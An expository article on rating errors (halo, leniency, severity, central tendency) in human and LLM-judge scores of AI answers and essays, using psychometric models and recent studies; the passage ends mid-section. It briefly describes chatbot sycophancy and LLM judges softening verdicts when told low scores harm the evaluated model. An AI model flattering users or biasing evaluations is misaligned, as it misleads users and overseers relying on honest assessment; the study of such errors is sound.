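# Halo, leniency and central-tendency errors in trait ratings of AI behaviour

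## Trait ratings of AI answers and what counts as an error in them

A trait rating is a score for a general quality that a grader infers from behaviour. Employers rate workers for reliability, for example, and teachers rate essays for style. Researchers and AI companies now rate chatbot answers in the same way, scoring how honest, warm or sycophantic an answer is on a scale of, say, 1 to 7. Sycophancy here means a language model's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them instead of informing them. The grader may be a person or another large language model (LLM), known as an LLM judge.

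Psychologists have studied errors in such scores since 1920, and three are considered classic. Leniency is a grader's tendency to score too high across all answers, and severity is the tendency to score too low. Graders show central tendency when they avoid the ends of the scale, so that scores cluster in the middle. Halo occurs when a grader's overall impression influences the scores on several traits, making those scores more alike than the traits themselves are. Nearly all of the older evidence comes from people rating employees, soldiers or pupils. Whether it applies to AI answers is an open question, because what is being rated is different and often the grader is too.

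### Who rates AI answers, and for what

Much published work uses ratings from paid online workers, LLM judges, or both. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) collected 2,500 answers from 25 models and had them scored on five traits, including guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Three LLM judges rated the whole set, except that no judge rated models from its own developer, and 151 people from the crowdsourcing site Prolific rated a subset of 300 answers. When Contreras averaged the scores for each model, people and judges agreed moderately (a mean correlation of .51 over the five traits). People agreed with one another only modestly on single answers, which is why such studies average over many graders. Experts replace paid workers where the judgement needs training, as in medicine or law. Users also grade answers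 when they click a thumbs-up, but that gives a single rating of the whole answer, not of a specific trait.

The scores are used to compare models, and some of the comparisons appear in safety reports. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit, where it outscored Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on a variety of measures. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of the method, reports 2,300 sessions for each model, drawn from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. One language model plays the user and sets up the situation. A separate judge model then scores the resulting behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions, including honesty and character, and its honesty score is a trait rating in the same sense as a foreman's rating of a worker's industriousness.

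Developers also train models on scores. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of explicit grading criteria in evaluation, safety work and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the score becomes a reward, and training shifts the model toward higher-scoring answers. An error in the score then affects the model as well as the report on it.

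The harm an error does depends on how the ratings are used. If the same grader scores two models and adds one point to every rating, the comparison between them is unaffected, but a model may pass a threshold it would otherwise have missed. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of LLM judges that mark student essays, describes similar effects in schools, where severity affects who crosses a placement threshold, while halo and a narrow range of scores distort the profile of strengths and weaknesses that a student receives. An audit with 30 dimensions also produces a profile, which these two errors could plausibly distort as well, although the evidence comes from essays.

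### Traits and observable items

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with a speech about the fall of the Berlin Wall "in 1991", although the wall fell in 1989. A grader could be asked "How sycophantic is this answer, from 1 to 7?" or "Does the answer correct the user's false date?" The second question is an observable item, which means it is about something one can point to in the text. If two graders disagree on it, they can check whether the answer contains a sentence correcting the date. To rate sycophancy, a grader has to notice the relevant features, decide how much each one counts, and turn the result into a number, and none of these steps leaves a record. Decomposition replaces one trait rating with several observable items and combines their results by a rule.

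Questionnaires often mix questions about observable behaviour with questions that require inference. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed eight statements about a chatbot, "B", in conversation with a user, "A", and asked readers how far they agreed with each on a five-point scale. "Disagreed with A's points" is close to observable. "Appeared eager to please A" concerns a motive that the reader has to guess. "Showed excessive flattery" falls in between, because a reader can point to flattery in the text but has to judge whether it is excessive.

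The survey by Chen and colleagues orders grading criteria by how finely they divide the task. A holistic criterion produces one overall verdict, an analytic criterion a separate score for each dimension of quality, and an atomic criterion a yes-or-no answer to a minimal proposition. Atomic criteria overlap a good deal with observable items, but the two are not the same. A yes-or-no question such as "Is the answer honest?" is still a trait rating, because the grader infers honesty from everything the answer contains.

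An observable item may also miss part of what people mean by the trait. Contreras compared verbosity ratings with word count, which is directly observable. Across the 25 models, the LLM judges' verbosity scores correlated .87 with the average number of words, so the judges' ratings were close to a measure of length. The human scores correlated only .44 with word count, which is harder to interpret. People may have had something else in mind, such as padding, but their average ratings were also noisy. With a reliability of .31, those averages could hardly have correlated above about .55 with any measure.

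### A score and its parts

Rating data form a three-dimensional table of answers, traits and graders, in which each cell holds one grader's score for one answer on one trait. In *Rating the Ratings*, a review of research on staff appraisal, Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) regard the full table, in which every grader scores everything, as ideal but seldom feasible outside the laboratory. LLM judges have made the full table much cheaper to produce, but human graders still fill in only parts of it. In Contreras's study, 151 people produced 906 ratings, about six answers each, so someone who gave low scores may be a severe grader or may have been assigned poor answers. In the sycophancy studies, each participant read a single conversation, so researchers cannot tell from one participant's scores how severe that person is. They can only average over the eighteen or so people who read the same conversation.

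An invented case makes the errors easier to see. Five answers, A to E, have these reference scores, that is, the scores that count as correct, on a scale of 1 to 7:

| Answer | Honesty | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 2 |
| E | 3 | 4 |

Both columns average 4, the middle of the scale, and the correlation between them is exactly 0. Some honest answers are warm and others are cold, and knowing only an answer's warmth would not help a grader predict its honesty.

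What a grader actually writes down will differ from the table. A simple way to describe the difference is this equation:

score = reference score + c − k × (reference score − 4) + g + e

Each grader has a constant c that applies to every score they give. It is positive for a lenient grader and negative for a severe one. The number k, between 0 and 1, pulls each score toward 4. At k = 0 there is no pull, and at k = 1 the reference score has no effect. The term g is the grader's overall impression of a particular answer, and it is the same for every trait. Over many answers g should average zero, because an impression that was favourable on average would be leniency, which c already covers. The term e is noise that differs for every score.

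If a grader has c = 1 and k = 0.5, with g and e at zero, then answer A, whose reference score for honesty is 6, gets 6 + 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 6, which is correct. Answer B, whose reference score is 2, gets 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Leniency and central tendency cancel for A, so nobody could detect either from A's score alone, but they add up for B. Both are visible across all five answers, because the honesty scores average 5 instead of 4 and range from 4 to 6 instead of 2 to 6.

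Halo can be seen only when the grader rates more than one trait. If the grader likes answer B and adds a point because of it, B's ratings for honesty and warmth both go up by a point. The grader likes some answers and dislikes others, so the two columns of ratings rise and fall together. The reference scores for the two traits do not correlate, so any correlation between the columns beyond what noise produces by chance comes from the grader.

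Leniency therefore shows mainly in the mean of the scores, central tendency in their spread, and halo in the correlations between traits. But each error can also affect another of these measures. Shrinkage leaves the mean unchanged only because the reference scores average 4. The impressions behind halo increase the spread of each trait's scores, which can hide shrinkage. And a real scale stops at 7, so a very lenient grader scores the best answers closer together.

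The many-facet Rasch model is a related equation that accounts for the fixed categories of a rating scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to nine LLMs that labelled human-written social media comments, rather than AI answers, for hate speech. In this model, the logarithm of the odds that a grader picks one category rather than the one just below it equals the hatefulness of the comment, minus the difficulty of the question, minus the severity of the grader, minus a threshold for the category. Severity therefore has its own term, like c with the sign reversed. The model has no term for a grader's impression of a particular comment, so that impression can appear only in the residuals, the parts of the scores that the fitted model does not predict.

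### When a pattern is an error

A high mean, a small spread or strong correlations between traits don't by themselves show rating errors, because the answers may really be good on the whole, much alike, or both warm and honest. Saal and colleagues give the example of weight lifters rated for strength, whose average will be well above the middle of the scale even if the rater isn't lenient.

Reference scores close this gap where they exist. They usually come from experts, or from answers that researchers constructed to have a known property. Rehani and colleagues used conversations with two versions of a chatbot, one instructed to agree and flatter and the other to challenge the user, and treated the instructions as the ground truth. They had first checked that people perceived the two versions as different, so even this reference rests partly on human impressions. In their second study, readers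 scored the flattering version far higher on uncritical agreement (4.46 against 2.70 out of 5) but only slightly higher on excitement (3.93 against 3.51). Three LLM judges rated a larger set of conversations from the same pool, and their scores for the two versions differed by roughly two points on both traits.

The judges may have let the flattery influence their excitement scores, which would be halo. Or the flattering chatbot may really have sounded much more excited, and the human readers underrated the difference. The scores fit either explanation, because the instruction determines only which chatbot was supposed to flatter and provides no reference score for excitement. Telling the two apart requires the true correlation, the degree to which flattery and excitement go together in the conversations themselves. It is 0 by construction in the five-answer example, but it is rarely known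 for real AI answers.

### How the three errors got their names

Thorndike's *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920) started from ratings of employees at two industrial companies. Scores for traits as different as intelligence and reliability correlated highly and evenly, and Thorndike suspected that they reflected a general feeling about each man. According to Saal and colleagues, Kingsbury in 1922 listed halo with "high-low raters" and a fear of making distinctions, the forerunners of leniency and central tendency, but measured none of them. Kneeland introduced the word "lenient" in 1929, and Ford added "severe" in 1931. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, compares rating methods by the spread of their scores and the absence of halo.

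Researchers agreed on the names of these errors but not on their definitions. Saal and colleagues reviewed more than 20 articles published in three psychology journals between 1975 and 1977, and found four different measures of halo, three of leniency, and four of central tendency or the related error of range restriction. Some researchers defined leniency as scores higher than the performance deserves, others as an average score above the midpoint of the scale. Under the second definition, a perfectly accurate grader counts as lenient if the answers are good enough to average above the midpoint. Researchers also confused central tendency with range restriction, which is the use of only a narrow part of the scale, whether or not it is in the middle. For example, a grader who gives every answer the same score near the top of the scale shows range restriction but not central tendency.

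Whether one rating form showed less halo or leniency than another could depend on how the error was measured. In a comparison that the three authors ran themselves, police sergeants rated their subordinates on a graphic scale, where the rater marks a point along a line, and on a mixed standard scale, where the rater says whether the person is better than, equal to or worse than a series of descriptions. The graphic scale showed less halo when halo was measured by the correlations between traits, but the mixed standard scale showed less when it was measured by how much each sergeant's scores for one officer varied across traits. A principal-component analysis, which looks for a few common dimensions behind the scores, showed no difference between the scales. The measures of leniency also disagreed. The mixed standard scale showed less leniency when judged by average scores, and the graphic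 scale showed less when judged by the skewness of the score distribution.

The equation above suggests one way in which measures of halo can give different results. If each grader has a private impression of each answer, graders will disagree about which answers are good, and a test for such disagreement will detect the halo. If all graders share the impression, for instance because everyone likes polite prose, they will agree and the test will miss the halo, even though the correlations between traits are still too high.

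Saal and colleagues proposed sorting the measures by the property of the scores they describe: level (the mean), dispersion (the spread) or the relations between traits (the correlations). They also wanted researchers to report these properties first and look for the cause separately, since a high average may come from the graders, the form or the people being rated. Newer work on LLM judges uses the same terms and has the same problem. *LLM Judges as Raters* measures halo in essay scores through the residuals of a many-facet Rasch model and compares the result with trained human graders. This comparison shows whether a judge has more halo than trained graders, but not whether its scores correlate more strongly than the traits in the essays do.

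## Leniency and severity as scores that sit too high or too low

Reference scores make leniency and severity easy to see. If a grader adds 1 to every score in the five-answer example, the honesty scores change from 6, 2, 4, 5 and 3 to 7, 3, 5, 6 and 4, and their average rises from 4 to 5. The ranking stays the same, with A still the most honest answer and B the least, but the chatbot's average honesty score of 5 out of 7 is one point too high.

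### What a high average can show

Without reference scores, an average of 5 could equally come from a lenient grader or from an accurate grader scoring better answers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) met this problem in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, when they reanalysed human ratings of news summaries, most of them written by language models. On a scale of 1 to 7, most of the 15 raters gave few low scores and many 7s, especially for factual accuracy and coherence. The summaries may have been good, or the raters may have been unable to tell the levels of the scale apart.

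Differences in leniency are easier to detect when several graders score the same answers. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), five LLM judges scored AI agents on customer-support tasks, and one of them, Gemma-4-31B, gave higher average scores than the other four on all five dimensions. All the judges scored the same agents, so the agents' quality cannot explain the gap. But the gap only shows that Gemma is lenient relative to the other judges, because Gemma could be accurate and the other four severe.

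A low pass mark can look like leniency. Suppose an answer passes if it scores at least 4 for honesty. A, C and D pass by the reference scores, and E also passes with the lenient grader. An accurate grader with a pass mark of 3 would pass the same four answers, so the pass rate alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. People choose the pass mark and can openly debate how honest an answer has to be, whereas leniency changes the scores without anyone having decided to change them.

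A grader can also be severe on one trait and lenient on another. If someone adds 1 to every honesty score and subtracts 1 from every warmth score, their average over both traits is correct even though every score is wrong. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026) describes a milder case, in which an LLM judge scored AI-written reports on bias in criminal sentencing 0.05 lower overall than human evaluators. The judge was much more severe on how well the reports discussed the limitations of their data (0.75 from the judge, 0.94 from the humans), but slightly lenient on how well they explained p-values (0.89 against 0.84).

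### The many-facet Rasch model

If every grader scored every answer, their averages would be enough to compare their severity. When graders score different answers, the many-facet Rasch model can separate a grader's severity from the quality of the answers they happened to get. In symbols, the version that Sachdeva and Boudol used is:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, in logits, of category k (for example, a 5) against the category just below (a 4). The right-hand side contains the quality of answer n (θₙ), the difficulty of scoring well on trait or question i (δᵢ), the severity of grader j (αⱼ) and the threshold for category k (τₖ).

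Suppose an answer has a quality of 1, honesty has a difficulty of 0.5, and the threshold between a 4 and a 5 is 0. For a grader with a severity of 0, the log-odds of choosing the 5 over the 4 are 1 − 0.5 − 0 − 0 = 0.5, or odds of about 1.65 to 1. Between those two scores, this grader will choose the 5 about 62% of the time. A grader with a severity of 1 will choose it about 38% of the time, and one with a severity of −1 about 82% of the time.

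Software estimates all of these terms together, but only if graders score some of the same answers. If one grader gives answer B a 5 and another gives it a 3, the second grader seems to be two points more severe, and a 4 from them for answer C would correspond to about a 6 from the first grader. The analysis needs many shared answers, because any single difference could be noise. If two graders have no answers in common and no other graders link them, the software can't put their scores on a common scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish mention three to five raters per answer as typical, but warn that this is not enough if one group of raters scores a set of answers that no one else scores.

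Even if every grader scores every answer, the scores can't reveal an error that all the graders share. If we add 1 to the quality of every answer and 1 to the severity of every grader, θₙ − αⱼ stays the same, and so does every probability that the model predicts. The data therefore fit good answers with severe graders just as well as poorer answers with lenient ones. Analysts have to choose the zero point. They can make the severities sum to zero, so that each grader's severity is relative to the average of the group, or set the severity of a trusted human reference to zero.

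Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, criticise the standard many-facet Rasch model for assuming that all graders are equally consistent and that each grader is equally severe towards everybody. In their extension, a grader's severity can vary between subjects and can depend on the subject they rated just before.

Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each pairing of an LLM with a question to measure the model's severity on that question alone. Higher scores in their data meant more hateful comments, so a "lenient" rater is one who readily flags comments as hateful, which most people would call strict. All nine LLMs were more lenient in this sense than the median human rater. Of the 90 pairings, 30 differed significantly from the model's general severity. Every LLM was more lenient than its general severity predicted on the overall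 question of whether a comment was hate speech, but most were more severe than predicted on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, a difference that a single severity value for each LLM would have hidden.

### Why correlation misses severity

Researchers often check an LLM judge by correlating its scores with human scores. The correlation depends on how far each score lies from its grader's average. Adding 1 to every score a grader gives also raises that average by 1, so these distances and the correlation don't change. In the five-answer example, the lenient grader's honesty scores correlate perfectly with the reference scores, even though all five are wrong.

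Cohen's kappa measures how often two graders give the same score, beyond what chance would produce. Severity lowers kappa because shifted scores match less often, but noise lowers it too, so a low kappa doesn't show whether the judge is severe. High agreement doesn't prove accuracy either. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) points out that raters can agree on a biased assessment, and that raters who differ in severity should give the same comment different scores.

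The average size of the differences is more useful here. *SecRespond* (2026) tests how well AI agents respond to a cyberattack, and compares its LLM judges with a security expert who graded a sample of the agents' work without seeing the judges' scores. Their scores had a correlation of .96, which alone is compatible with any amount of severity. But the scores differed by only 0.15 points on average, so a judge's mean score could be at most 0.15 points from the expert's. The LLM judges were slightly stricter than the expert.

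### An audit of twelve LLM judges

More detailed evidence on the severity of LLM judges comes from student essays rather than AI answers. *LLM Judges as Raters* is an August 2026 preprint by Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, an independent researcher, who pre-registered his hypotheses and the rules for deciding them before collecting data. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen each scored 977 Portuguese essays three times. Students had written the essays as practice for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam that awards up to 200 points for each of five competencies, or 1,000 in total. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays, but the provider withdrew the twelfth, Sonnet 4, during the study.

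On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points. Eleven of the twelve judges were severe. All of their correlations with the human scores, however, fell between .47 and .56. Here are five of the judges:

| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human score |
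|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | .53 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 |
| Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 |

Llama 4 Maverick and Sonnet 4.6 have the same correlation, although their average scores for the same essays differ by 149 points. A school that chose between them by correlation would have no reason to prefer either, but its pupils' marks would be very different depending on which it chose.

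The human scores for these essays come from websites that correct practice essays, and the dataset doesn't identify the graders. If the graders were generous, the judges look more severe than they are. This doesn't affect the 219-point spread, which compares the judges with one another. The English essays have a better reference because two trained raters scored each one independently. Every judge was more severe than these raters on all four sets of essays. The two raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will usually cover a wider range than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' was still 8 to 15 times as large.

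Averaging repeated scores from the same judge does not remove its severity, which affects every score. A judge's severity can also change with the wording of the rubric and the kind of score requested. Rewording the rubric hardly changed the order of the judges from lenient to severe in Portuguese (a rank correlation of .89) but changed it a good deal in English (.56). When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five separate ones, some judges' severity moved by almost 0.8 standard deviations of the human scores. There is therefore little reason to expect a judge to be as severe when rating honesty in chatbot answers as it is when rating essays, and researchers would have to measure its severity again.

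### Version changes and calibration

The judges' severity also changed between model versions. On average, Sonnet 4.5 scored the Portuguese essays 45 points higher than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 scored them 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.6 was 19 points more severe than Opus 4.5, and Llama 4 Maverick was 71 points more severe than Llama 3.3 70B, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more lenient than Nova Lite. Chance is unlikely to explain any of these five shifts. Some may have come from software changes on the hosting platform, because Sunkavalli reached every model through the same one.

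If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two years, its pupils' scores would fall by 133 points even if they wrote equally well. The honesty scores of successive chatbots could shift in the same way if their developer changed the judge in between, although the audit did not test this. Kappa changed clearly in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that such shifts would leave it unchanged and so go unnoticed. A more direct check is to have both versions score the same few essays. With 20 essays, this would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point shift would need about 100 essays.

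The simplest way to correct a severe judge is calibration. People score a sample of essays, and the judge's average difference from their scores is subtracted from all its scores. Without calibration, the judges' root mean square error (an average that gives large errors more weight) on the Portuguese essays was 191 points. Calibration on 10 essays reduced it to 167 points, and larger samples added little, with 30 essays reducing it to 162 and 100 essays to 160. A version that also adjusted the spread of the scores reduced it to 154, so most of the error remained.

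A judge's squared error is the square of its average difference from the human scores plus the variance of the individual differences. Subtracting a constant removes only the first part. Sonnet 4.6 had a total error of 243 points and an average difference of 189, which leaves √(243² − 189²), or about 153 points. Llama 3.3 70B had a total error of 183 and an average difference of 30, which leaves about 180. If both were corrected perfectly, Sonnet, the most severe judge, would therefore follow the human scores more closely than Llama, the only lenient one. Some of the remaining error may be noise in the human scores. On some sets of essays, the judges' severity also depended on how good the essay was, which no constant can correct.

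The pass mark was 600. Before calibration, Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays even though their human scores were high enough to pass. Calibration on 100 essays cut that share to 10% but raised the share wrongly passed from 1% to 16%. The judge still got about a quarter of the essays wrong, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of the twelve judges should make pass-or-fail decisions on its own.

### Correcting human scores of AI summaries

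Severity leaves a ranking intact only if all graders score the same answers. If a severe grader scores most of one chatbot's answers, that chatbot will look worse than it is. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish examined whether this kind of error had affected a well-known comparison of AI systems, in which OpenAI collected ratings of summaries produced by 19 sources. Most were language models, but they also included human writers and a method that copied the first three sentences of the article.

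Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a many-facet Rasch model to 6,312 ratings. Most of the 15 raters had severities near zero, but three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. By raw averages, the best language model was T5, which had learned from example summaries. After correction for rater severity, two models that OpenAI had trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that developers who rely on raw averages may choose the wrong system.

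The two authors call their analysis a proof of concept, and there are reasons to be cautious about the new ranking. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of an article, so a severe rater should have lowered every system's scores by about the same amount. The correction also covered each rater's use of the scale, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to severity. And because they could not estimate a single model for all the systems, they fitted a separate one for each. Quality estimates from separate models are comparable only if they share a zero point. The study is good evidence that human graders of AI output differ in severity, but weaker evidence about which system was best.

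### Why graders are lenient

Raters sometimes have a motive for giving high scores. A manager who has to explain a poor rating to an employee may prefer to give a better one. People who rate anonymous chatbot answers have no such relationship to protect, but Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that these raters may be less well trained and less motivated than the career raters who mark large exams.

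An LLM judge doesn't have to face the author of an answer either, but in *Context Over Content*, three judge models gave milder verdicts on the same answers when the prompt mentioned that low scores would have consequences for the model under evaluation. This shows that the scores depend on what the prompt says about their use, but it doesn't establish a motive. Judges might also favour their own work, though the evidence on AI output is reassuring so far. In *SecRespond*, no judge gave noticeably higher scores to models from its own family, and GPT-5-mini scored the sentencing reports slightly lower than people did, even though it had written them.

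Unclear standards are a second reason, and this one clearly can apply to models. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and Zhai, 2025) compared how three trained human raters, GPT-4 and an older kind of machine-learning classifier scored what science teachers had written about videos of lessons. In one task the teachers analysed the pupils' thinking. In the other they evaluated how the teacher in the video responded, which leaves more room for interpretation. The variance in severity between graders was 0.249 on the first task and 6.343 on the second. GPT-4 was the most lenient grader on both tasks and the classifier the most severe. With only five graders, two of them extreme, the exact variances don't mean much. But GPT-4 was more lenient than the human raters even though it had a rubric and three scored examples for each task.

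Baek, Hur and Kim (2026), in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, varied the standard used to score AI output. Four language models recommended treatments for 16 fictional patients with diabetes, and the same four models scored the recommendations from 0 to 100. Without a rubric, the average scores were between 74 and 78 on all seven questions. With a rubric that listed what a good recommendation for each patient had to include, they were 8 to 50 points lower. A judge without the rubric may not know that something is missing and may give credit for a plausible text. Some of the difference could also come from the format, since judges with the rubric scored each element separately while judges without it gave a single number. The comparison has no human scores as a reference, so it does not prove that the lower scores were right.

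Telling the judges how strict to be affected scores much less than the choice of judge did. Prompts that demanded more detail for a full score lowered scores by only about 2 points compared with lenient prompts, while Gemma-4 gave scores 13 points higher than Qwen-3.5 did.

Other features of the prompt can change a judge's severity without anyone intending it. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of their ten questions, four of the nine LLMs became significantly more severe. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing a higher category fell by almost half. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested the tone of the prompt. Eight LLM judges scored how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3, so this again is not evidence about AI answers. The rubric stayed the same while the text around it ranged from rude ("Don't waste my time with explanations")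 to extremely polite.

Only one judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, responded consistently to tone. With a neutral prompt, it scored passages 0.54 points higher on average than the human assessors. Both rude and very polite prompts made it stricter, and its kappa with the human scores rose by about 0.05. Stricter scoring could raise agreement without making the judge any better at judging relevance. If a judge is 0.5 points too lenient and a rude prompt lowers its scores by 0.2, its average will be 0.3 points off and agreement will tend to improve. If the judge had been 0.5 points too severe, the same prompt would have put it 0.7 points off. Across the seven judges in the main analysis, agreement did tend to rise when the average moved closer to the human one and fall when it moved away (a rank correlation of −.68 between the change in distance and the change in agreement).

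Zhang and Li point out that their rude prompts also discouraged explanations, so tone may not be the only cause. The effect on rankings was small. A standard measure of ranking quality never changed by more than 0.011 on average, although in the worst case the order of the passages correlated only .74 with the order under a neutral prompt. If tone had only added or subtracted a constant, the order would have stayed the same.

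## Central tendency as scores that cluster in the middle of the scale

In the five-answer example, a grader with central tendency might halve each score's distance from 4, the middle of the scale. The honesty scores of answers A to E would then change from 6, 2, 4, 5 and 3 to 5, 3, 4, 4.5 and 3.5. The average would still be 4 and the ranking would be the same, but the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average, would fall from 1.41 to 0.71.

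Central tendency can change which answers fall above or below a cut-off. If an answer needs a 5 to count as honest, A and D pass by the reference scores, but D fails with this grader, who gives it a 4.5. A rule that flags answers scoring 2 or lower should catch B, but misses it because this grader gives it a 3. The gap between two chatbots' average scores would also halve. If the form accepts only whole numbers, some of the ranking is lost too, because a grader who rounds 4.5 down and 3.5 up gives C, D and E the same score. Without rounding, the scores still correlate perfectly with the reference scores, so correlation doesn't detect central tendency, just as it doesn't detect severity.

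### Other reasons for a narrow spread

If a different grader gives the five answers 7, 5, 6, 6.5 and 5.5 for honesty, the standard deviation is again 0.71, but the scores cluster around 6. This is range restriction at the top of the scale, combined with leniency. Telling the two graders apart therefore requires looking at where the scores lie as well as at their standard deviation.

A narrow spread can also come from answers that are alike, or from averaging the scores of several graders. Suppose the reference scores have a variance of 2 and each grader adds independent noise, also with a variance of 2. One grader's scores then have a standard deviation of 2, while the averages of 16 graders have a standard deviation of about 1.46. The spread narrows because averaging cancels most of the noise, even though no grader has pulled scores toward the middle, and the real differences between the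 answers remain. A fair test therefore compares single scores with each other, or averages taken over the same number of graders.

### How to measure it

With reference scores, the simplest measure is the standard deviation of the grader's scores divided by that of the reference scores. This ratio is 0.5 for the grader who halves every distance, but noise can hide the problem by spreading the grader's scores out again. The slope of a line that predicts the grader's scores from the reference scores is more reliable because random noise doesn't change it on average. The slope is 1 if the grader doesn't shrink the differences between scores and 0.5 if the grader halves them.

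Researchers also count how often a grader uses each score. The counts show which part of the scale the grader avoids, but they reveal an error only if the researchers know how often each score should occur.

The many-facet Rasch model can represent central tendency as widely spaced thresholds, which make the middle score cover a wide range of quality. For example, suppose a grader uses a three-point scale to rate a good answer with a quality of 1.5, and severity and difficulty are both 0. With thresholds at −1 and 1, the grader gives the top score about 60% of the time and the middle score about 37%. With thresholds at −3 and 3, the top score falls to about 18% and the middle score rises to about 81%.

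The version of the model in the previous section has one set of thresholds for all graders, so it can't show that one of them avoids the ends of the scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits separate models to summary ratings from people and from LLM judges, so each group has its own thresholds. Analysts still have to compare the thresholds with the quality of the answers, because widely spaced thresholds have little effect if every answer is mediocre.

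### An LLM's ratings of chief executives

Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, tested whether an LLM rates people's work the way managers do. In published ratings from firms with five-point scales, managers rarely use the lowest two scores, and most employees get the middle score or the one above it. Rilke and Sliwka asked GPT-5-mini to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of S&P 500 companies on a scale from 1 ("Unsatisfactory") to 5 ("Outstanding").

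About 60% of the executives received a 3, "Meets Expectations", and almost none received a 1. These scores could be correct, since nobody has defined what an executive must do to meet expectations. Rilke and Sliwka therefore used a second scale, on which 5 meant the best fifth of S&P 500 executives and 1 the worst fifth, so each score should go to 20% of them. GPT-5-mini gave a 1 to only 0.2% and a 2 to 3.4%.

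The scores show both clustering and leniency. Central tendency alone would make the top and bottom scores equally rare and leave the average at 3, but the average was 3.57. The new scale spread the scores out more than the first one had, mainly by producing more high scores.

Lack of information may explain part of the clustering, since the prompt contained only the executive's name, the company and the year. A grader who knows nothing else about someone will make the smallest error on average by guessing the middle fifth. That would not explain why the average score was above 3.

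### When a pull toward the average is correct

Another experiment by Rilke and Sliwka shows that some shrinkage can make scores more accurate. Online workers had typed out text from 100 hard-to-read images, ten on each of ten pages. GPT-5-mini saw a worker's result on one random page, along with the average for all workers (42.5%), and estimated the worker's result over all ten pages.

Its estimates lay almost exactly on a line:

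estimate = 20.2 + 0.525 × result on the page

A worker who got 80% on the page received an estimate of about 62, and one who got 10% received about 25. Both estimates are closer to the average than the page score was, as they should be, because a very good or bad page is partly luck. The estimates were also close to the best predictions of the workers' actual results that could be made from a single page. People who did the same task weighed the page about equally well on average, but individuals differed widely. People also rated workers about 10 points higher when the rating determined the worker's bonus, while GPT-5-mini's ratings did not change.

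A judge that reads a whole chatbot answer has better evidence than one that sees only one page in ten. But honesty can depend on facts the judge can't check, so a cautious score may sometimes be reasonable even then. That score should move toward the average score for the answers, which need not be the middle of the scale. In the typing task, GPT-5-mini's estimates moved toward the average of 42.5, not the midpoint of 50.

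Ratings of the same workers also provide good evidence that vague labels cause clustering. When GPT-5-mini rated the workers from "Unsatisfactory" to "Outstanding", 56.5% received the middle score. When it had to place them in fifths, the clustering and the leniency disappeared. The information about each worker was the same, so the difference came from the scale. Unlike in the executive study, the judge also had the distribution of results, so it could work out each worker's fifth.

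### Rating several at once

Psychologists have found that human raters use more of the scale when they see several answers together and can compare them. When GPT-5-mini rated executives in groups of three or five, its scores spread out more, but the share given the lowest score rose to only 0.8% in groups of five. The average score also rose, so the leniency got worse.

The results were better with job applications. Rilke and Sliwka had GPT-5-mini write applications for three entry-level jobs at five levels of quality, and a separate instance of the model rated them without knowing the levels. The intended levels serve as reference scores, although nobody checked independently that each text matched its level. When the judge rated applications one at a time from "Unsatisfactory" to "Outstanding", it was mostly lenient and usually gave the worst ones a 2 or a 3. When it rated them in groups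 of five, the average score fell. When it also used the scale of fifths, it gave each score to roughly 20% of the applications, as it should.

An even distribution is weak evidence of accuracy, because a judge that ranked each group of five from 1 to 5 would always produce one, even if three of the applications were poor and should all get low scores. But the scores also moved closer to the intended levels. On the scale of fifths, the average error was about 0.68 points for applications scored singly and 0.16 points lower for those scored in groups of five. Groups of three brought no clear improvement on that scale.

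### Compressed essay scores and regression to the mean

At first sight, the essay audit in *LLM Judges as Raters* found a much larger distortion. Sunkavalli sorted the Portuguese essays by their human scores. The LLM judges averaged 62 points above the human scores on the weakest fifth of the essays and 216 points below them on the strongest fifth. If the judges had only been severe, they would have averaged about 88 points below the human scores in both groups, as they did over all essays. Their scores instead seem compressed.

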